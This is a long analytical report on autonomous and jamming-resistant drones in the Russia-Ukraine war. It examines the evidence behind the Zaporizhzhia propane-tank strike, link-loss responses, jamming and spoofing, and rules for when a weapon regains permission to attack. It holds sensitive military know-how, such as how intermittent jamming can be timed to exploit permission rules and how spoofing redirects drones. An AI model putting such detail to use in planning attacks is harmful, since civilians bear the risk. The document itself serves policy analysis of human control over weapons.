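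According to the article, the V2U flies for up to an hour at 60 kilometers an hour and reaches 60 kilometers behind the front. Flying that far would take the whole hour, leaving little or no time to search. At 30 kilometers, it would have at most half an hour left.

According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the New York Times found that on some V2U test flights a person had already picked the target and the software handled only the last stretch. A wrecked V2U might have been on a flight like that or on one where it chose its own target, so the equipment does not show that every V2U chooses its own.

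Kharkiv's mayor, Ihor Terekhov, said in May 2026 that Russia had programmed V2Us specifically to attack gas stations. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026) reports his count of 15 strikes on 11 stations in a week. Repeated strikes on one kind of place show that someone intended them, but not whether the software recognized gas stations or flew to coordinates, which are easy to find on a public map.

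In early July, Serhii Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defense minister, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia builds in large numbers. According to InternetUA, this one carried only a camera and a computer, and Beskrestnov called the find "a bad sign" because it resembled the V2U. He expects navigation, target search and attack to become fully autonomous.

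His description is good evidence that nobody was steering this Molniya by radio, but weaker evidence that it was searching for a target. Molfar describes a simpler module on some Molniyas that uses a camera and a small computer only to navigate. A drone with that module could fly to a fixed point chosen before launch, and it would look much the same to an observer.

### Ukraine's Hornet and the handover at a target area

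The clearest claim that a drone can search for a target after losing its control link is about the Hornet. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report published by Modern Ghana, ISW's George Barros says the Hornet can "independently select its target" in Russian-held territory, even without a connection to the pilot. He also says the precise role of AI in the drone remains unclear.

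France 24 could not settle the question. The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not respond. Videos posted by Ukrainian units show a red square appearing around a truck before the dive, but they don't show whether the software or an operator chose the truck. The footage comes from the drone's own camera, so the video downlink must have worked for at least most of the flight. The videos are therefore poor evidence of what the Hornet does without a link.

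Zhluktenko, by contrast, says the operator has already chosen the target when the signal drops. Both descriptions may be accurate if the drone has more than one mode or if units use it differently.

Ukraine's Defense Ministry describes another arrangement for its medium-range drones. According to Euromaidan Press, operators fly the drone to a designated target grid, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting. The system searches the video for military equipment and automatically places a tracking marker on a target it recognizes. The handover depends on the drone's location rather than on link loss, so it could happen while the operator still has a good connection.

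The ministry does not say whether a person has to confirm the marker before the drone dives. If so, the software suggests targets to an operator. If not, the drone chooses its own target within an area that people selected.

Ukraine is also testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets on their own, according to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* (2026), which cites his statement, adds that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks.

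### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a group of about six Russian Molniya drones attacked Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometers from the front. One exploded near a gas station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

A New York Times investigation published on August 24 drew on the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. In their reconstruction, operators programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. As it approached, its software picked the exact object to hit, most likely one of the propane tanks it was trained to recognize. According to DroneXL, the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

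Meduza cites as evidence that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also found Jetson Orin computers inside, which the US company Nvidia sells for robotics and image recognition. One computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said experts could view its stored terrain images and read code showing what kinds of target the drone could recognize and attack.

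Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. Officials showed reporters two wrecked drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographs showed its product. The company denied selling it in Russia but said resellers offer it widely. The description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in publicizing Russian attacks on civilians.

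It is also uncertain which drone the code came from. Officials told the newspaper that they had read the computer of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but several Molniyas struck the city. The Insider refers to computers found in the wreckage of other drones, and Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Drones from the same series of attacks probably ran similar software, so this uncertainty only somewhat weakens the case.

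The strike was part of a wider campaign. Acting mayor Regina Kharchenko counted 54 strikes on the city's gas stations in the 24 days to July 27, which killed four people and injured 29, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2 (2026). Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May. Local air-defense officials told The New York Times that the tests mainly target fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but the officials do not know why. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, thinks Russia is trying to find and correct the system's mistakes.

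CSIS's Kateryna Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. It is a much stronger case than the one in Libya, because the date, place and names of the dead are known, and reporters have seen the hardware.

### What wreckage and code can show

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | No operator could steer the drone by radio | It may have flown to a fixed point chosen before launch |
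| No radio transmissions | The drone was not sending video to an operator | A drone with a receiver could still get commands without transmitting |
| Camera and powerful computer | The drone could analyze images in flight | It may have used them only to navigate |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could find its way without satellites | Which object it was meant to hit |
| Code listing types of target | The software could recognize those objects | Whether the function was on, and what it picked on this flight |

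The pieces of evidence are more convincing together. A drone without an antenna or transmissions was almost certainly flying without an operator, and it would be strange to install software for recognizing propane tanks on a drone that needed only coordinates. The code shows what the drone could do, though DroneXL treats it as proof of what the drone was doing. The same software could also serve a drone whose crew had marked one particular tank on a photograph before launch.

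The point of impact often helps to identify a target, but here the drone hit a wall. The investigators had to infer from the code and the drone's direction of flight that its target was the propane tanks.

A record made during the flight would be much better evidence. It could contain the picture in which the software found its target, the score it gave the match and the other objects it rejected. No published account mentions such a record. Even a complete record could not show why someone had put gas stations on the list.

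Before this strike, someone decided to attack gas stations, operators sent the drone to one of them, and developers trained the software to recognize propane tanks. If the investigators are right, the software then chose one object at the station. The label "fully autonomous", used in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), makes these human decisions easy to overlook. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute instead described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool, trained in simulation to hunt specific objects.

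The chair of the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons has described them as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening (quoted in Sari, 2026). Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone fits that description depends on whether choosing one tank at a station that a person had already picked counts as selecting a target.

### Why recognizing a truck is not enough

Recognition software can establish that an object looks like a truck. But whether attacking the truck is lawful depends largely on facts that its appearance may not reveal, such as what it is carrying, who is using it and who is nearby. An army can hire a civilian truck to carry ammunition, and a military truck may be carrying wounded soldiers or prisoners.

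In January 2020, for example, a ship unloaded more than 500 civilian four-by-fours in Benghazi. Haftar's forces could turn them into "technicals," light trucks with mounted weapons. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that it would not normally treat a shipment of such vehicles as a breach of the embargo, but that the scale and destination should have raised suspicions. It also had a video in which someone said the vehicles were for "the Marshall," meaning Haftar. To a drone overhead, any one of them would have looked like an ordinary pickup.

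Better recognition would not solve this, because a gas station's tanks look the same whether it supplies army vehicles, which might make it a lawful target, or serves only residents, which would not. The software in Zaporizhzhia may have identified a propane tank correctly, but Kharchenko says the city's gas stations have no military significance.

Bode and Watts recommend limiting weapons that search for their own targets to objects that are "military objectives by nature," a phrase from the International Committee of the Red Cross. They also recommend limiting the area and duration of a search and banning use in populated areas. Their rule would allow attacks on tanks and air-defense radars. It would not allow attacks on a civilian truck, even while the truck is carrying ammunition and is a lawful target. Armies that want to cut supply roads therefore have a reason to resist the rule.

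Human operators make mistakes about trucks too, especially when the video is poor. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* notes that it is often extremely difficult to tell who is a non-combatant in a conflict zone. But an operator with a working link can follow a truck to see where it goes, ask another unit about it or decide to wait.

Planners can make up for some of this by choosing the search area carefully. If reconnaissance shows that only military vehicles use a certain road, a drone that attacks any truck there will usually hit a military one. This works only while the reconnaissance remains accurate. If evacuees start using the road after launch, nobody can send that information to the drone without a link.

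## How can jamming turn a link-loss response against its owner or bystanders?

If a drone always reacts to link loss the same way, an enemy can trigger that reaction by jamming. Jamming can make a consumer drone land, but a weapon built to attack despite jamming stays in the air and may only become less accurate. This may have happened in Kyiv on December 2, 2026, when Russian drones hit sites across the city and killed ten people. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, has proposed that weapons lose permissions as soon as conditions worsen and regain them slowly. His rule would protect bystanders, but it could also let an enemy create a safe zone by jamming.

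### Triggering the response on purpose

A jammer cannot steer a drone, but plain noise is enough to trigger whatever link-loss response the designers or crew chose. That response may give the defender a stationary target, a captured drone or a trail back to the crew. A drone that destroys itself after a short timeout is the easiest to defeat, because a few seconds of jamming will trigger its self-destruction.

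The defender first has to learn which response to expect. Watching a few jammed drones may be enough, since drones of the same model with the same settings react the same way. Crews could vary the response between missions, but would then have to remember what each drone will do.

Some counter-drone research relies on this predictability. *Distributed Estimation and Control for Jamming an Aerial Target with Multiple Agents* (Papaioannou, Kolios and Ellinas, 2023) describes a team of drones that chase an intruder and jam its satellite navigation. Each pursuer measures the intruder's position by radar, predicts its path a few steps ahead and plans a course that keeps the intruder jammed while interfering as little as possible with the other pursuers. It flies the first step, then repeats the process. Pursuers can follow an intruder around buildings, and they need less power than a jammer on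 the ground because they get closer.

All this works only if jamming makes the intruder end its mission. Papaioannou and colleagues assume that uninterrupted jamming will do so by forcing the drone to carry out its fail-safe procedure. They base this on consumer drones, many of which land when they lose satellite navigation and fly home when they lose the controller. The team had confirmed the landing response in earlier experiments, but tested the pursuit only in simulation. A gap in the jamming could also let the intruder continue, since some drones cancel the fail-safe procedure when the signal returns, as the Falcon 8+ does when its control link is restored.

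Spoofing can give the defender some control over where the drone ends up. A returning drone flies until its measured position matches the stored home point. If false satellite signals place it 2 kilometers north of its true position, it will stop 2 kilometers south of home.

In December 2011, Iran captured a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, and claimed to have used both jamming and false navigation signals. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the control link to force the drone onto autopilot, then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to fake, so the engineer's account is possible but unproven.

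### Weapons that attack anyway

Consumer drones abandon their flights when jammed because their makers want to avoid accidents and their owners want the aircraft back. A one-way attack drone is not meant to return, so its designers have little reason to make it land and good reason to choose a response that might still hit something. A Shahed on a preloaded route can continue without a control link, and an FPV drone with a target lock can finish its dive.

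Jamming such a weapon cuts it off from its operator or makes it less accurate, but the warhead still comes down somewhere. Over open country, that usually helps the defender. Over a city, the effect depends on what the drones would otherwise have hit. Scattering them puts more residents in danger if they were aimed at a bridge, but may put fewer in danger if they were aimed at apartment blocks.

### The Kyiv attack of December 2, 2026

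Kyiv built its electronic defenses in two steps, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio expert, who now advises Ukraine's president. The Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform relayed his December 3 account. Ukraine first set up a system to stop Russian drones from using satellite navigation to find their targets. Russia then began steering them by radio, and for a month Shaheds hit bridges, warehouses, gas stations and businesses in the capital. The mesh-controlled strike on the Inkom business center in late September probably happened during this period.

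Ukraine responded with a second system, which jams the radio links. In *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026), Beskrestnov describes a rushed operation in which manufacturers worked around the clock and equipment went up at hundreds of locations within a few weeks. He said the system forced Russia to pause, upgrade its Shaheds and look for other technical solutions.

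On December 2, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones. The attack damaged four apartment buildings, an educational institution, the National Opera, the German Embassy and 37 vehicles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Meduza's *Russian drones hit central Kyiv, killing at least 6* (2026) gave an early count of at least six dead, and later that day Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old*, reported ten dead and 59 injured.

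Beskrestnov wrote the same day that Russia was now attacking with drones that guide themselves, because one system blocks satellite navigation and the other blocks radio control. He said these drones were hitting Kyiv "practically 'at random'", as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. He added that jamming cannot bring down a Shahed or direct it toward a particular area.

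He said Shaheds normally search for a target after losing remote guidance and continue until they run out of fuel, but that Russia used a different algorithm in the December 2 attack. The New Voice of Ukraine does not report what that algorithm was. If he is right, jamming a Shahed's remote guidance normally starts an autonomous search, but it may not have done so on December 2.

The next day Beskrestnov emphasized navigation instead. He called Susanin, a new Russian optical navigation system, imperfect and inaccurate, and said readers could see this for themselves, according to 24 Kanal. He also described a third behavior, which Kyiv residents had seen in November. Jammed Shaheds lost their position and circled over the city and its suburbs in search of a signal instead of crashing. This gave air defenses more time to shoot them down but also kept live warheads over people's homes for longer.

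### What is known apart from his explanation

Before launch, a crew loads Susanin with pictures of the ground along the route. In flight, the system compares them with the camera's view to locate the drone and correct its course. Ordinary satellite images from Google are good enough for basic orientation, Beskrestnov said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). Because the system needs no radio signal, neither of Kyiv's two defenses affects it.

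The evidence that Susanin exists is good, because people on both sides of the war say Russia uses it. In September, the Russian war correspondent Andrei Filatov said that Geran drones already used it, though Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Begin Using New Geran-5 Version With Autonomous Optical Navigation* (2026) noted that he did not say which models. Ukraine's military intelligence published its own findings on October 5, and Militarnyi's *Geran-4 Gets Russian Engine and New Navigation System* (2026) reports that the upgraded Geran-4 carries Susanin as well as satellite and inertial navigation.

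Susanin follows a route to a destination that people chose before launch. If a drone using it hits the wrong building, it has missed its target rather than chosen a new one. Even a modest error matters in a city. Militarnyi gives the Geran-4's speed as 400 to 500 kilometers an hour. At 450, it covers 3.75 kilometers in 30 seconds. If cloud hides the ground for that long and the heading is off by two degrees, the drone ends up about 130 meters to one side.

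Drones that search for targets should instead hit the kinds of object their software can recognize, wherever those are, while hits by drones with poor navigation should cluster around the places their crews chose. Air defenses make both patterns harder to see, because falling debris shows little about where a drone was heading. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drone debris sets cars ablaze near Kyiv opera house* (2026) attributes the fires there to such debris. Russia may also have aimed some of the drones at the city center.

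| Claim | Support apart from Beskrestnov |
|---|---|
| Drones damaged widely scattered sites on December 2 | City authorities and reporters |
| Some Geran drones navigate by comparing images | Ukrainian military intelligence and a Russian war correspondent |
| Two jamming systems protect Kyiv | Very little, since the published accounts rely on him |
| Shaheds search for a target after losing remote guidance | Earlier reports of Shaheds with cameras and AI modules make it possible |
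| The drones of December 2 chose their own targets | None |
| Poor optical navigation caused the misses | None, though it fits the known equipment |

Beskrestnov is a presidential adviser who publicly speaks for the jamming, so he has a reason to argue that it works. But he also says that Ukraine's own defenses are part of the reason drones hit unintended places, and that he has received abuse for this explanation, which makes the admission somewhat more believable. A map of the impacts, showing which drones air defenses had hit and what the recovered computers contained, would do much more to settle the matter.

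Even if his explanation is correct, switching the jammers off would not necessarily save lives. Russia could again steer drones accurately into gas stations and businesses, where people also die. Nobody has published a comparison of casualties per drone before and after the second system went up, and Russia changed its drones during the same months.

### Drones that strayed across borders

A long-range drone that loses satellite navigation can drift into another country. A heading error of three degrees puts it about 10 kilometers off its intended path after 200 kilometers. Under jamming, each drone drifts according to its own errors, while spoofing can push many drones the same way because they all receive the same false signals.

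On the night of September 9–10, 2025, Poland counted 19 violations of its airspace by Russian drones. Belarus's military said that electronic warfare by both sides had sent drones off course. The Polish government rejected this and called the incursion deliberate. The number of drones does not show which account is right, since a spoofer could have diverted a whole group. The incident is also weak evidence about how armed drones behave, because many of the drones that Poland recovered were cheap decoys.

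Ukraine's air force regularly reports Russian drones "lost from radar" separately from those it shot down. Jamming probably sent some of these astray, but the category can also include decoys that ran out of fuel. It does not show where each drone came down or whether it carried a warhead. The recorded cases therefore show that drones stray far from their routes, but they seldom show that jamming was the cause.

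### When the signal comes back

Under jamming, a lost signal may return for a few seconds and then vanish again. Oktenli deals with this problem in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point.

Oktenli looks at a weapon's permission state, meaning the actions its software may currently take without new human input. In one example, a loitering munition may attack inside an area that its commander has approved. The software withdraws this permission when the munition loses its link, its satellite position becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. Then one condition improves, for example because the link briefly returns. Software that restores permissions as readily as it withdraws them could allow an attack based on that one change.

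Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon loses a permission as soon as a required condition fails. Before it regains the permission, designers can require that good evidence has lasted for some time, that an independent source has confirmed it, that an operator has given new input, or some combination of these. Thermostats use a similar method, called hysteresis, when they turn a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it does not keep switching around 20.

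The permission would also apply only to the evidence it was based on. If an operator approves a strike on a truck, the link drops, and the tracker picks up a different truck when the view clears, the approval would not cover the second truck.

Designers would have to specify in advance the conditions for each action, from navigating to attacking. Testers would then jam the weapon and record how its permissions change, including whether they return too early. Oktenli doesn't give a standard waiting time, because a short-range defensive weapon facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians. The article reports no trial or simulation, so how well the rule works on a real weapon is still unknown.

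### A link that flickers on and off

Suppose a munition may start an attack only while its operator can abort it. Under the slow rule, the link must work for 15 seconds (an illustrative figure) without a break, and the camera must confirm the munition's position.

| Time | Link | Permission returns at once | Permission returns slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 s | Working | May attack | May attack |
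| 20–24 s | Lost | May not attack | May not attack |
| 24–26 s | Working | May attack | May not attack; the 15 seconds begin |
| 26–30 s | Lost | May not attack | May not attack; the count returns to zero |
| 30–32 s | Working | May attack | May not attack; the 15 seconds begin again |
| 32–36 s | Lost | May not attack | May not attack; the count returns to zero |
| From 36 s | Working | May attack | May attack from 51 s, if the camera agrees |

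Without the rule, the munition could begin a five-second dive at 25 seconds, and the operator would have a link for only the first second of it. If the software instead breaks off the attack whenever the link drops, the munition may repeatedly start and abandon attacks, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping."

With the rule, the munition cannot begin a new attack until the 51-second mark. The final wait lasts 15 seconds, or 300 meters of flight at 20 meters a second, and a moving target could escape in that time.

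The difference matters most when an enemy controls the interruptions. For example, the enemy could pause the jamming while a decoy is in view, allowing the munition to attack when it is most likely to choose the wrong target. Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming.

Oktenli recommends that losing the link should never give a drone new permissions. If Beskrestnov is right about the Shaheds' usual algorithm, they do the opposite, because losing remote guidance allows their software to look for a target that nobody selected. Oktenli's rule would protect a city's residents only if the attacking army adopted it.

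### Does stopping give the enemy a safe zone?

If a weapon stops attacking when jammed, the enemy can jam continuously and shelter inside the jammed area. Oktenli raises this objection himself and answers that leaving the permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission." A weapon that loses permission to attack should also still be able to do other things, such as navigate, keep tracking the target, move to a better position, relay data or return. Some kinds of target could remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors agree.

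Waiting out the jamming is a good response for a weapon that can stay in the air for a long time. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, so a jammer would have to run for most of that time to outlast it. Transmitting for that long makes the jammer easier to find and may also block its own side's radios and drones.

Waiting for the link to return works poorly for a cheap FPV drone. Suppose the drone has 15 minutes of battery and flies at 20 meters a second. Reaching a target 10 kilometers away takes more than eight minutes, which leaves less than seven for waiting and not enough for the trip home. A jammer that runs for seven minutes therefore defeats it. The drones in Jajcay's team could not have waited at all, because they could not hold a position.

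Slow recovery can also let a jammer maintain the safe zone with less jamming. With a 15-second wait, one second of jamming in every 15 would keep the permission from returning. Oktenli's option of new operator input would help, since a person might be able to check the picture and confirm the target in 14 clear seconds, though probably not in two.

The size of the safe zone depends mainly on which conditions designers require for an attack. An FPV drone without onboard guidance loses nothing under the rule, because it cannot aim without its operator. For a drone with a target lock, Oktenli would withdraw only the permissions whose basis has failed. If designers require just a steady lock on the object the operator marked, the drone can finish its attack under jamming and the enemy gains little shelter, but nobody can abort the attack. If they also require a working link, most cheap drones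 that reach a jammed target will be wasted. An army might accept that in a town, where a lost $500 drone matters less than a strike on the wrong vehicle, but it is unlikely to accept it along the whole front.

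## At what point does human judgment over the strike end?

An operator can no longer stop an attack once commands stop reaching the drone. If the drone has already locked onto a target the operator chose, and the lock holds, that choice stands until impact. If the drone is searching by itself, people made the last decision before launch, when they set where it could look and what it could attack. Crews often know before takeoff to expect jamming, so they have to make part of the judgment about the final seconds then.

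### Four meanings of "human control"

Armies, makers and critics all use the phrase "human control", but they can mean at least four different things by it:

- **Choosing the target:** a person picks out this truck, and not just any truck.
- **Approving the attack:** a person with the authority decides to use force against it now.
- **Being able to abort:** a person can still call off the attack, up to the moment of impact.
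- **Setting limits in advance:** before launch, people decide where, when and against what the drone may attack.

On a small FPV team, the pilot may choose and approve in the same moment, unless a commander has already given approval before launch.

In the strike near Borysivka that The New York Times described, the link dropped during the descent. The pilot and navigator had already chosen the building and approved the attack, so they lost only the ability to abort.

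A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut is close to the opposite extreme. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist and a drone manufacturer, reports that about two years earlier ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew toward the front and killed two Russian soldiers. If the manufacturer's account is right, people decided where and when to send the drones, but nobody chose or approved either soldier as a target.

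Writers on autonomous weapons usually sort them by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. As Bode and Watts use these terms, a person in the loop decides on each target or picks one from a list. A person on the loop approves targets that the software has found, or has a limited time to veto them. With the person out of the loop, the software selects and attacks targets by itself. These labels suit a weapon that works the same way throughout its flight. They fit a locked FPV drone less well, because a person is in the loop when the pilot marks the truck but nobody can intervene when the drone hits it.

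### What survives each link-loss response

The table assumes that commands stop reaching the drone and do not return before the flight ends.

| Response | Choice of target | Approval | Abort | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, land or return | No longer needed, because the attack stops | No longer needed | Not needed for the attack, but nobody can redirect a live warhead | Survive if the drone knows its position |
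| Disarm or self-destruct | No longer needed | No longer needed | Nobody can cancel the self-destruction | Survive if the trigger and fuse work |
| Hold the last course | Survives only if the target stays on that course | Survives only for that target | Lost | Usually very few |
| Finish the attack on a locked target | Survives while the lock stays on it | Survives, but rests on the last view the operator had | Lost | Survive |
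| Look again for a lost target | Survives only if the drone finds the same object | Does not cover a different object | Lost | Survive |
| Search for a new target | Lost, since people chose only a class of object and an area | Covers the mission but not the particular target | Lost | Survive, and are the only control left |

A drone can still break off an attack by itself, as the Harpy does when a radar goes silent. It is then applying a limit that its designers set earlier. This section does not count that as an abort, because no person makes the decision at that moment.

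Limits on a drone's strikes still apply after link loss only if someone has built them into the drone. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov described his unit's drone attacks on supply roads in an interview with Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit gets a section of road and sends drones there in "hunting mode", while intelligence officers say which vehicles and cargoes matter most. He said that the drones can recognize and attack a target without an operator, but that his unit's policy leaves the decision to strike exclusively to the operator.

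The operator can follow that policy while the link works. After the link is lost, the drone will not attack if its software requires a confirmation, which can no longer arrive, but it can attack despite the policy if the software does not require one. The officer did not say how the unit sets its drones for this situation, so his statement is good evidence of the unit's intentions but not of what its drones do when jammed.

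### How long nobody can stop the attack

The time during which no one can abort the strike equals the remaining distance to the target divided by the drone's speed. The table uses an illustrative speed of 25 meters a second for a locked drone and a walking speed of 1.5 meters a second for a person.

| Where the drone loses its link | Time until impact | How far a person can walk in that time |
|---|---|---|
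| 200 meters from a locked target | 8 seconds | 12 meters |
| 1 kilometer from a locked target | 40 seconds | 60 meters |
| 2 kilometers from a locked target | 80 seconds | 120 meters |
| At the start of an hour-long search | Up to 1 hour | 5.4 kilometers |

Even with a perfect link, an operator cannot abort right up to impact. The operator has to notice something, decide and act, and the drone then has to turn away. If this takes two seconds, the figure that Elbit advertises for its SkyStriker, a strike by a drone flying at 25 meters per second can't be aborted in the last 50 meters. Losing the link at 200 meters removes about six seconds in which the operator could still have aborted, and losing it at 1 kilometer removes about 38. Six seconds is barely enough to see a person step out of a doorway and react, while in 38 seconds an operator could watch someone approach, ask the navigator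 about it and still turn the drone away.

A longer lock range allows more time between link loss and impact, but that gap covers the whole distance only if the link fails right after the lock. A drone that locks on at 1 kilometer and keeps its link until it is 200 meters from the target has the same eight-second gap as one that locks on at 200 meters and immediately loses its link.

A drone that searches for an hour at 60 kilometers an hour can attack a target up to 60 kilometers away that no person has seen. If its software is allowed to choose any direction, it could strike anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometers. The drone can search only a small part of that circle, but nobody knows beforehand which part. Planners can reduce the uncertainty by confining the drone to a small area.

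### How pilots decide when to lock

A pilot who waits to lock onto the target sees it better and leaves less time between the lock and the strike, but is more likely to lose the link to jamming before getting the lock.

Published accounts describe what pilots do in more detail than how they decide. According to The New York Times, terminal guidance was meant to let pilots hand control to the software when they expected to lose communications. At Borysivka, jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones, so the crew had good reason to expect that loss. Mex, the Ukrainian pilot who can mark a car from 2 or 3 kilometers away, benefits from locking on early but leaves part of the choice to the software.

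*Ukranian Drones*, a longer copy of the New York Times article, also describes Andrii, who flew more than 100 AI-assisted missions with medium-range drones in 2025. He flew to areas where reconnaissance had found a valuable target, then handed control to the software for the attack. Much of the judgment about what to hit therefore comes before the pilot sees anything, and the lock mostly confirms that the drone has found the right object.

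None of these pilots mentions a minimum image quality, a maximum distance for locking on or a rule about people nearby. Their units may well have such rules and keep them secret. Without access to any such rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a pilot who expects jamming locks onto less certain targets than one who doesn't. Crews have an incentive to lock on early, because they may lose the drone and the target if they wait for a better view, while locking on too early mainly endangers whoever is near the wrong object.

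### The comparison with homing weapons

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, argues that weapons that finish an attack on their own are not new. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) begins their US history with Fido, a torpedo first used in combat in May 1943. Aircraft dropped it into the sea, where it steered toward the sound of a German submarine. Heat-seeking missiles followed in 1958. In each case, a person chose what to attack and the weapon then guided itself to the target.

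Work derives proposed rules for the US military from this history. Only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and they remain responsible for the result. They must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether noncombatants are present. Once they have begun the attack, weapons "may complete the sequence on their own without further human oversight." Work does not require that every weapon can be aborted, but commanders can require it when the situation calls for it.

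Work's best example is an air-dropped weapon called the CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which picks a vehicle and attacks within seconds. Giving every warhead a supervisor would take 40 operators. A mortar crew cannot recall a shell after firing it, and Work says nobody demands such supervision of unguided weapons. He adds that a blanket rule requiring it could push commanders toward less precise weapons.

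By this standard, a locked drone leaves more of the choice to a human than the CBU-105 does, because the drone's pilot marked one particular vehicle. Bode and Watts make a similar distinction, citing Paul Scharre's observation that homing munitions have very little time and space to search for targets, whereas the operator of a loitering munition may not know when or where it will strike.

A drone that begins an open-ended search after link loss resembles the LOCAAS, a weapon that the Pentagon rejected, more than it resembles the CBU-105. According to Work's history, the US military developed the LOCAAS in the 1990s and after as a small weapon to search for missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles, more than 2,000 times the area that the CBU-105 covers (about 1,500 by 500 feet). It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that it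 would attack the wrong things, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let a person check its targets, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to jam.

The comparison between locked drones and earlier homing weapons is weaker over a village than over open sea. Work himself attributes the low risk of the CAPTOR, an anti-submarine mine that attacked without supervision, partly to the absence of civilian objects underwater. A drone diving on a truck in a street may be near civilians, and its cheap camera can drift off the target. The long use of homing weapons shows that armies have accepted attacks they cannot abort, but not that the ability to abort matters little where civilians live.

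### Control that is weak before the link fails

Bode and Watts argue that human control over loitering munitions is already eroding even while the link works. They distinguish three ways of keeping control: designing limits into the weapon, restricting where and for how long people use it, and ensuring that its supervisor can make a real decision. Their study concentrates on the last two because little public information exists about the first.

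An operator can step in at several points when using the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition with a video link. The operator sets the area where it will wait, can change its flight path, inspects the target before approving an attack, and can abort if the situation changes. If the Harop loses its link before the inspection, the choice of area is the only human judgment that remains.

Bode and Watts are most concerned about unpredictability in weapons that fly far and stay in the air for a long time. In a blog post about the study, they write that loitering munitions meant for use against people can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometers. The exact target is unclear at launch. An operator may inspect it later, but only if the link still works when the weapon finds a possible target.

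They also question the value of an inspection. Under stress, operators may trust the software too readily, or know too little about the scene to challenge a target it suggests. The maker of the Warmate munition says one operator can control up to ten at once. An operator who split a minute equally among ten video feeds would spend six seconds on each.

Some pilots' accounts support this worry. According to *Ukranian Drones*, the Bumblebee's software draws bright green squares around possible targets, including foot soldiers, often before the pilots can spot them. A pilot who locks onto a square before seeing the target is relying on the software to identify it. A pilot named Serhii said that early Bumblebees needed a professional pilot but that now the drone "can fly with a newbie." Easier flying may let pilots pay more attention to the target, but it also lets less experienced people choose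 it.

The Cove's *Doctrine vs Reality*, a paper on an Australian Army website, finds a gap between doctrine and practice even where no AI is involved. A soldier who flies an armed FPV drone makes a targeting decision that, under Western doctrine, requires a qualified observer with formal training and delegated authority. The soldier may lack that training or authority even with a perfect link and full power to abort.

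Bode and Watts acknowledge that they cannot verify how crews use these weapons in combat. They identify ways control could weaken but do not measure how often operators approve the wrong target. Work cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan, where misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces. Human operators made most of those mistakes. Work takes this as a reason to let software help, but it equally supports Bode and Watts' point that a person's approval can be badly informed. It doesn't show that a drone choosing alone would make fewer mistakes, which would require comparing drones and human operators on similar targets.

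### Instructions written before launch

A third view is that people exercise control through what they decide beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", a document that governs an autonomous system while nobody can communicate with it. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

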